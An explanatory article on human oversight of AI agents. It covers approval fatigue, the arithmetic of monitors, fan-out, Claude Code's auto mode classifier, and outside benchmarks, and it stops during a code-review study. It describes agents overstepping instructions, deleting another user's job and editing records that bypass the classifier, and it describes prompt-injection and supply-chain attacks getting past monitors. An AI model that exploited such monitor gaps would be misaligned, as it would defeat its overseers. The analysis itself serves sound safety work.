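# Human oversight of AI systems in use: monitoring, steering and repairing misalignment at scale

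## What overseeing an AI system in use involves

Human oversight of an AI system in use means that a person supervises the system and has the authority to change what it does or undo its effects. Engineers worried about the same job in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits long before anyone supervised AI. AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or editing files, have made the job harder because they may take many steps between one human instruction and the next.

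The overseer is the person responsible for noticing what the system does and correcting it. In a large organisation this may be someone on a security team, but often it is the user. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how users pursue their own goal and must at the same time judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate.

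### Misalignment, mistake and attack

Misalignment in use means that a deployed system does something its user or operator did not ask for or would not want, whatever the cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates instructions, which are what a developer explicitly asks for, from intentions, which are what the developer wants. An agent that keeps asking for confirmation after the developer told it to stop has broken an instruction. Suppose instead that a developer asks for pagination on a web page, wanting numbered pages, and the agent builds an endlessly scrolling list. The agent has arguably followed the instruction but missed the intention.

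Tang and colleagues count a case of misalignment only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the chat log. This makes misalignment countable but leaves out cases the developer fixed by hand or never noticed. An overseer cannot accept the same restriction, because the unnoticed cases are the most likely to do lasting damage.

The pagination example is close to being the user's own mistake. If a user names the wrong folder for deletion and the agent deletes it, the mistake is the user's, because the request plainly covered the action. But when the request leaves a gap and the agent fills it with a plausible guess, both are partly responsible for the result. Tang and colleagues attribute 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread a developer's intent to an underspecified request.

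A similar line separates attacks that cause misalignment from those that don't. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. It defines an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and no one else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can be read by an observer as a contribution to the task. If hidden text on a web page tells an agent to send files to a stranger and the agent obeys, it fails the first condition, so the result is misalignment in use caused by an attack. A thief who steals a password and downloads the files himself has also attacked the user, but the agent has done nothing wrong. Whether misalignment comes from an attack or an internal fault matters mostly for the response. An internal fault calls for better instructions or a changed system. After an attack, someone must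 also block the route the attacker used and expect the attacker to look for another.

Ning and colleagues add that a slow or failed attempt at the right task still counts as aligned. An overseer therefore doesn't have to treat every clumsy step as a warning sign.

### Three tasks and what they require

An overseer monitors the system, steers it while it works, and repairs what went wrong. Steering means giving instructions, interrupting the system or revising plans. Repair means undoing the effects or changing the system so that the fault does not recur. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists much the same kinds of influence: intervening during execution, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting the system's parameters.

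They also give four requirements for a person in this position to be able to reduce risk. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would make a difference, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and choose that action. The person also needs self-control, the ability to decide on the action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, the will to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives fatigue and drunkenness as examples of lost self-control.

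For fast systems, it helps to divide the list a little differently. Epistemic access splits into seeing the relevant fact and understanding it, since either can fail on its own, and time should be a separate item alongside the power to act. Suppose a coding agent, told to clear out old test files, is about to delete a folder that holds the only copy of some customer records.

- Monitoring fails if the command never appears on the overseer's screen, or if it appears and the overseer does not know what the folder holds. It fails too if the overseer has no right to open the folder and look, or if the command scrolls past in a second among fifty others.
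- Steering requires the overseer to see that the agent is still running and to understand which instruction would stop the deletion. It also requires a stop button that works, pressed before the command finishes. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to give the person influence.
- Repair requires a record of what the agent deleted, someone who can tell which files mattered, a backup with permission to restore it, and enough time before other work comes to depend on the damaged data.

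Repair is the task people most often take for granted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that a rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as sending an email. The paper also argues that effective oversight, even where possible, costs money and reduces the autonomy that people wanted the agent for.

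### Before, during or after

People can oversee an AI system at three points. They can approve each action before it runs, usually through a permission prompt, where the user accepts or refuses the action. They can let the system run while remaining able to intervene. Or they can review the work afterwards.

Of these arrangements, only approval in advance stops a bad action by default, because the agent can't act until the person agrees. It is also the slowest, and repeated prompts can lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The researchers suggest requiring explicit approval only for consequential steps. For other work, the agent would finish a logical unit before the user reviews it, so that the user can judge related changes together.

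When a human supervises a system with the power to intervene, an action goes ahead unless somebody objects, rather than waiting for approval. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used this arrangement in a simulation of military drones. The software alerted the operator before arming or firing a weapon, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto. The veto can help only if the operator is looking at the right aircraft during those 30 seconds.

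Reviewing an AI system's work afterwards scales best, because the reviewer can sample, sort and take time. But the reviewer can then only repair mistakes, so this approach suits work that stays in draft until somebody accepts it, such as a proposed code change, far better than payments.

Most real arrangements mix the three. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the mixture as a problem of allocating attention, because a supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents and the system must be designed to pick out the agents that deserve scrutiny. An automated monitor, a program that is often itself an AI model, reads an agent's record and flags suspect behaviour. Escalation, which means passing a flagged case from the monitor to a person, is therefore a central part of the system.

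### Why watching is hard

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. When a system is usually right, people can easily come to rely on its output instead of looking at the evidence, and this has no bad consequences until the system is wrong. Sterz and colleagues also note the opposite error, in which people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. They consider the evidence on human oversight mixed, since operators have also caught real errors by automated systems.

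A person's attention also declines over a long watch. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind must wander. That person may fail even with every necessary control and display. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and notes that it can begin unnoticed, long before any particular failure gets past them.

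In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge combined these difficulties into one argument about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But taking over requires skills that fade without use and a feel for the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. An operator who must act at once in an automated plant lacks both the practised skills and the feel for the process.

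Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, as showing that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody must notice when the alarm system fails. A company installs an automatic controller because the controller can decide faster and use more information than a person can. The person overseeing it therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

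She recommended automatic alarms and regular practice controlling the process by hand or on a simulator. She argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

AI agents are easier to oversee in one respect, because an agent leaves a trajectory, the full record of what it saw, wrote and did, which a person can read later at human speed. The point about skill still seems to apply, since nobody can judge a program without knowing how to program. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that using agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper, and for agents in particular it relies on self-reports and early studies, so the mechanism is better established than the size of the effect. Dissanayake,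 Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) give a related warning in *Looks Fine to Me* that is easier to accept as it stands, that a user can go on prompting, reading and approving while hardly evaluating anything. They reserve the term "effective oversight" for recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment. The European Union's AI Act already makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty.

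### The arithmetic of flags

Three numbers describe how well a reviewer or a monitor works. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that it flags (statisticians call this recall). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real. Precision depends on the other two numbers and also on how common harm is. If a fraction b of all actions is harmful, c is the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

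precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 AI agents that each take 200 actions a day, or 200,000 in total. One action in 10,000 is harmful, so there are 20 harmful actions a day. If overseers spent 30 seconds reading each action, they would need about 1,667 hours a day, which is the full working time of about 208 people on eight-hour shifts.

The company installs a monitor with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Each day it flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions and about 2,000 of the 199,980 harmless ones. Of these 2,018 flags, 18 are real, a precision of 0.9%. At five minutes each, the flags take about 168 hours to review, or a full shift for 21 people. That is a tenfold saving, but the job is still dull, because each reviewer checks 96 flags in a shift and on average fewer than one is real.

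Reviewers under those conditions will dismiss some correct flags. If they recognise 80% of the correct flags, the company catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful actions. Five or six harmful actions a day still get past, roughly two because the monitor missed them and three or four because a reviewer did. Reviewers may recognise fewer than 80%, given what Bainbridge wrote about rare events.

| Invented fleet, per day | Flags | Real flags | Precision | Review time |
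|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every action | none | n/a | n/a | 1,667 hours |
| Monitor: 90% catch rate, 1% false alarms | 2,018 | 18 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Monitor: 100% catch rate, 1% false alarms | 2,020 | 20 | 1.0% | 168 hours |
| Monitor: 90% catch rate, 0.1% false alarms | 218 | 18 | 8.3% | 18 hours |

The last two rows show that most of the workload comes from false alarms. Cutting false alarms to a tenth removes almost nine-tenths of the workload, while a perfect catch rate leaves it unchanged. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in about 11,000 harmless actions.

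For the same reason, a monitor's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision in use, where harm is much rarer. Ning and colleagues built a monitor that checks each proposed action before it runs and, when it flags one, sends the agent an explanation. On their test set, with the best-scoring of four underlying AI models, it caught 76.8% of misaligned actions at a precision of 89.9%. But 44% of the steps in that set were misaligned. The published figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 6.8% of the harmless steps. At that rate, the invented fleet would produce more than 13,000 false flags a day against 15 real ones, so roughly one flag in 900 would be real. This estimate may be too high, because everyday actions are probably easier to clear than the harmless steps in the test set. Those steps came from runs chosen or altered to contain trouble, and an annotator had removed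 uninformative ones such as waiting.

The example leaves out two complications. First, it treats each action as harmful or harmless by itself, although several steps that look harmless can together cause damage. Second, it doesn't specify whether flagged actions wait for review. Making them wait would delay 2,000 harmless actions a day, but if they run immediately, reviewers can only repair the damage afterward.

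### How many machines can one person run?

The flag count treats oversight as a stream of separate decisions. Robotics researchers came at the problem from the other end and asked how many machines one person can keep going. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time (NT), the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is roughly the time a person must then spend to set it right. One robot takes up the fraction IT / (IT + NT) of the person's time, and the number of robots that fit, which they call fan-out, is the inverse:

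fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If an agent works usefully for 20 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 5 minutes of attention (its interaction time), one person can run 20 / 5 + 1 = 5 agents, and 1,000 agents need 200 people. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes or halving the interaction time raises the number of agents per person to 9.

The "plus one" is the machine receiving attention, which adds to the work done only if it keeps working meanwhile. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* makes this explicit by counting only active machines. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so it counts as active. Its neglect time is close to zero, so one person drives one car. A factory robot stands still during set-up. An agent waiting for an answer to a permission prompt is also idle, so the person with five agents has on average four at work.

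Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having contestants race to search simulated mazes, each with 18 robots available. The simplest robots, which stopped at any obstacle, gave a fan-out of 1.46. Robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles gave 5.11, and 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles. Making one type of robot five times faster lowered its fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, because each robot needed help sooner. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, which means a person could not keep even one of them running continuously. A faster agent likewise gets more done between requests for help, but the requests come closer together.

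The formula overestimates how many agents one person can handle when several need help at once. The person can handle five only if their requests arrive in perfect turn, and even then is busy for the whole of every 25-minute cycle. If two agents stop together, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, a limit that would allow three agents here rather than five. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo likewise found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

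Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting time (WT) into the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 5 minutes reduces the five agents to 20 / 10 + 1 = 3. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones, and accounting for the measured waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the interface. The interface with the 30-second veto had the smallest drop. Queues caused only a minor part of the delay. The average wait in a queue was 35 seconds, compared with 264 seconds for a problem the operator had not noticed. Only three people used each interface, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, as the researchers caution.

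Trust also affects fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage. Olsen and Wood saw users redirect robots early because they did not believe the robots would cope. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore splits neglect time into the time a robot can manage alone and the time its operator thinks it can. The wider the gap, the further the real fan-out falls below what the robot's ability would allow. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

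A maze robot in trouble stopped moving, which its operator could see on the screen. But a software agent that has misread its instructions usually carries on, so its neglect time can end without any signal. If an hour passes on average before somebody notices, one person can oversee only 20 / 65 + 1, or about 1.3, of the agents in the example.

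## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the automated check that replaced them

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task in a terminal or code editor, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's machine. Until August 2026, it asked for the user's permission by default before most steps that could change anything. On 14 August, Anthropic switched the default on most paid plans to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The company published catch rates for both kinds of review, so the two can be compared.

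### How a permission prompt works

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code can read the files in its project without approval. Before it edits a file, runs a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system, such as one to delete a folder) or accesses the network, it stops and shows the user the proposed action. The user can approve it, refuse it, or turn off further prompts for commands of that kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes much the same arrangement as it existed before auto mode.

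A permission prompt protects the user only if the user reads the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic contrasts it with how users treat plans, in which the agent describes what it will do before editing anything. Users reject 39% of plans. But people can reasonably differ over a plan, and rejecting one is easy because the agent revises it. A routine command gives them much less to disagree about, so the gap between rejection rates of 3% and 39% is consistent with reflexive approval but doesn't establish it.

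The ways users avoided the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice permits almost anything. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, so auto mode had no human check to replace in those sessions.

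Requiring approval for every low-level call causes approval fatigue, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that it also obscures the decision reviewers are supposed to make. A user who answers forty prompts about moving single files may never be asked whether the agent should be reorganising that folder at all.

Prompts also limit how many agents one person can run. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. This would count as a longer neglect time in the fan-out formula only if the unattended work stays acceptable, which a count of interruptions does not measure.

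### What auto mode does with an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps from the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, with some exceptions, such as organisations that use the company's configuration for American health-privacy law. Users can switch back with a keystroke.

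Anthropic's internal incident log includes an example of what the check is for. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job whose name looked closest, and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. In auto mode, such an action goes through a series of checks in a fixed order.

1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it through, and an ask rule brings up an ordinary prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let any code run.
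2. If no rule settles the matter, read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory go ahead without review, apart from edits to certain protected locations. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can inspect such edits later through version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, the AI model that stands in for the user. This includes shell commands, network requests and work that the agent hands to other agents. The command to delete the job would arrive here.

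The classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5, receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple look-ups, and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the contents of files, web pages and command output, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of the job or made it up.

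The classifier's instructions treat what the user asked for as authorised and everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. For example, if a user says "Cancel my job" and the agent chooses which job to delete, the classifier should block the deletion because the user did not identify a job. At launch, the instructions also contained more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and skipping review on shared systems.

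The classifier works in two passes. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In Anthropic's tests at launch, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second pass also allowed some actions that the first had rightly blocked, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

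Anthropic had only 52 such cases, so 17% means about nine misses, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user wrote for permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

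When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list while the agent continues. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked and the agent continues, though Anthropic originally ended the run in this situation.

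In auto mode, a mistaken block usually means that the agent has to try once more, and the user doesn't have to do anything. If people had to review the blocks instead, the work would add up quickly. In the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents, a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a catch rate of 83% would produce about 800 mistaken blocks and 17 correct ones a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 68 hours. But a user who learns that 49 in 50 blocks are mistakes has little reason to look at the list of blocked actions, and so may not notice that the agent tried something dangerous. Someone would have to discover the attempt later from the records, which is what OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is meant to do.

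### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment it reported in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

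The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The decline over the session does look like fatigue, but its size is uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

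Anthropic also reported that auto mode caught 800 commands the testers missed, while the testers caught 6 that auto mode missed. Readers can calculate the other cells in the comparison from these two counts.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company required both approvals, so that a command ran only if neither the person nor the classifier objected. If the two failed independently, their combined catch rate would be

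1 − (1 − 0.890) × (1 − 0.136) = 90.5%

The testers would then have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught 6. Together, auto mode and the testers stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. This is probably because some commands looked less alarming than others, and both the testers and the classifier had to judge commands by how they looked. Whatever the reason, multiplying the two miss rates underestimates the risk left by a double check. This calculation applies to people who answer a long run of prompts. People who see only a few difficult cases a day might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

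Another limitation is that Anthropic commissioned and published this study of its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own code. An engineer who owns a database has a stronger motive to read a command that touches it, and may know things that no tester could, such as which folder holds the only copy of some records. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. An engaged owner would probably do better than 13.6%, but would have to do more than six times better to match auto mode.

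The planted command may also have been an easy one for the classifier to reject. A command that has nothing to do with the user's request is easier to reject than one that goes a step too far in carrying it out, and most of the 52 real cases at launch involved going too far.

A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment, or for the product in the August announcement. The published figure is still the 0.4% from launch, which was based on 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Anthropic has since switched the default classifier model and added rules, and either could have changed the rate.

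The announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a roughly 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁶) of at least one mistaken block.

### Flagged sessions and commissioned attacks

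Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database that customers depend on. The share was 2.4% among flagged sessions in auto mode.

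These are real projects with owners, which answers one objection to the experiment, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. Users chose their own mode, and many choose manual approval when a mistake could do serious damage. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure, to verify each step by hand. If others do the same, serious production accidents will cluster in manual sessions even if manual review works well.

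The sample also includes only sessions that the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions and six serious accidents, all of them flagged. If the system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the accident shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for instance, the system also flagged blocked attempts in auto mode. Without the number of sessions behind each percentage, the reported gap supports Anthropic's claim only weakly.

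Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both groups of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

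This result is sounder than a retest on known attacks would have been, because the test used unseen ones. But Anthropic did not report the false alarm rate before and after, so the improvement may have come partly from blocking more actions in general. The company cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on ordinary work.

A second commissioned test concerned prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later outside report of attacks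 that got through auto mode, in a small number of trials.

### What outside researchers found

Auto mode did much worse on an independent benchmark of harder requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine system maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or cancelling stale jobs. Each request has a clear purpose but an unclear scope or risk. The test environment puts things the user may delete next to similar things that must stay. Auto mode let through roughly four in five of the unauthorised actions the agent attempted.

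Part of the explanation is the second step of the decision order, which lets edits to project files skip the classifier. These edits made up more than a third of the actions that changed anything. In the simulated environment, the records of jobs and stored objects were files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited those records directly, sometimes removing entries it had no permission to touch. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the check and had only used the most natural tool available. The classifier also passed most of the unauthorised actions it did review, and it blocked nearly a third of the harmless ones.

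Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic measured accidental oversteps in ordinary work, while they deliberately tested the limits of what the user had authorised. They tested only one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulated systems in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. An AI judge labelled the actions, although a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The finding about file edits is less dated than the rates, because Claude Code still approves most edits in the working directory without review.

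In the same study, the agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks of this kind with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a small gain. Auto mode clearly helped with restarting services, where it blocked unauthorised restarts of live systems.

A second difficulty would remain even if every action went to the classifier. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the text of a command may not reveal its effects. Programmers routinely type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but a project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes. It removes a folder of build products in one project but could remove the source code and its whole history in another. A reviewer, whether a person or a model, cannot tell these cases apart from the command alone.

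Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the twins. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with the network disabled, then gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed. When they replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper and changed nothing else, harm fell to 6.9% and wrong blocks to 2.0%.

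Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The tasks also suit a system built to find hidden effects. Still, the twins isolate the cause convincingly. When the reviewing model had the full conversation but no report of effects, it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the twins, so stricter review of the text would mostly have added false alarms. The method also can't undo effects that leave the isolated copy, such as data sent over the network.

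Anysphere's code editor Cursor has a similar check that partly fixes the problem of judging scripts without seeing their contents. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewing model can open files before deciding, so it can inspect a Python script that the agent wants to run. This exposes the reviewer to anything an attacker has written in the file, a danger Anthropic avoided by withholding file contents. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Neither number is a false alarm rate, since some of the blocks were presumably correct.

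### Fixed limits against case-by-case judgement

All these systems check whether a particular action is acceptable. The alternative is to decide beforehand what the agent can reach. In a sandbox, for example, the operating system prevents a program from accessing files outside certain folders or connecting to unapproved addresses.

When auto mode first appeared, the software developer Simon Willison argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that coding agents should run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections in a predictable way. He was unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI because they are non-deterministic, meaning the same model may block an action once and allow it the next time. He also noticed that the default rules allowed the agent to install the software packages listed in a project. If an attacker has tampered with one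 of those packages, the approved command installs the attacker's code. An attack of this type on a package called LiteLLM had come to light that same morning.

The August figures only partly persuaded Willison (2026). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He imagined a package whose instructions have the agent fetch "model files" before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and preferred to give agents no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

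Fixed limits can also be tested conclusively. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing both what they block and what they allow. One test uses the agent's ordinary account to attempt a forbidden write, which the system should refuse. Another uses the account with extra rights to check that the one intended action works and that closely related destructive actions still fail. These tests must be repeated whenever roles or tools change. No comparable test can settle what a classifier will do with the next command. A sandbox's limits also don't depend on how a command looks, so a sandbox shouldn't share the weakness that made the testers and auto mode miss the same commands.

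Fixed limits alone cannot separate wanted actions from unwanted ones inside the boundary. An agent that updates a database needs permission to change it, and the same permission may let it delete the tables. Anthropic adds that a sandbox takes work to maintain, because somebody must configure each new capability, and that tasks which need the network or the host machine break the isolation. These drawbacks matter because users who find the limits too tiresome can turn them off. But a sandbox can also save effort. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

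The two approaches are compatible, and Claude Code offers both. They differ when a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes. The classifier blocks uploads while that message remains in the conversation, but in a long session Claude Code condenses older messages to save space, and the instruction can disappear. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which applies in every mode. But a deny rule works by matching the text of a command, and according to the documentation, in one configuration the agent can run commands in forms that the rules don't match. A restriction enforced by the operating system does not depend on how the agent words the command.

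Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its engineers wrote at launch that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only for a different kind of reviewer, one who knows the system, has something to lose and faces few enough decisions to think about each. No published test of auto mode has measured how well such a reviewer does.

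Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion, and leave the rest to the classifier. One of them, Kai Zhou, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but goes back to approving each step when the agent comments on a colleague's code. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks production work by hand because "you're still responsible for what happens."

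## Programmers checking an agent's finished work: laboratory studies

A programmer who no longer approves an agent's individual actions still has to decide whether to accept the finished code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers found generated code hard to review and often relied on rules of thumb, such as whether the tests passed. Interviews can't establish how many faults such reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many the code contained. In a laboratory, experimenters can plant a known number of faults and count how many the reviewers miss.

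### Six tasks, two of them silently wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers, six as beginners and seven as advanced. In each task, the agent wrote one function directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent, and run a set of hidden checks. The code had to pass these checks before they could hand in the task, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

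In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, which made the checks fail and brought up a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, one that passes the available checks and gives no outward sign. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw how their first-round solutions had done before starting the second round.

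One task asked for a function that merges overlapping class times in the same room. The planted code merged two classes if the second started before the first ended or at exactly the same moment. It should have merged them only if the second started earlier. Suppose a participant tries three pairs of classes:

| Classes in one room | Correct result | Result with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 and 10:00–11:00 | One slot, 9:00–11:00 | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |
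| 9:00–10:00 and 11:00–12:00 | Two slots | Two slots |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 | Two slots | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |

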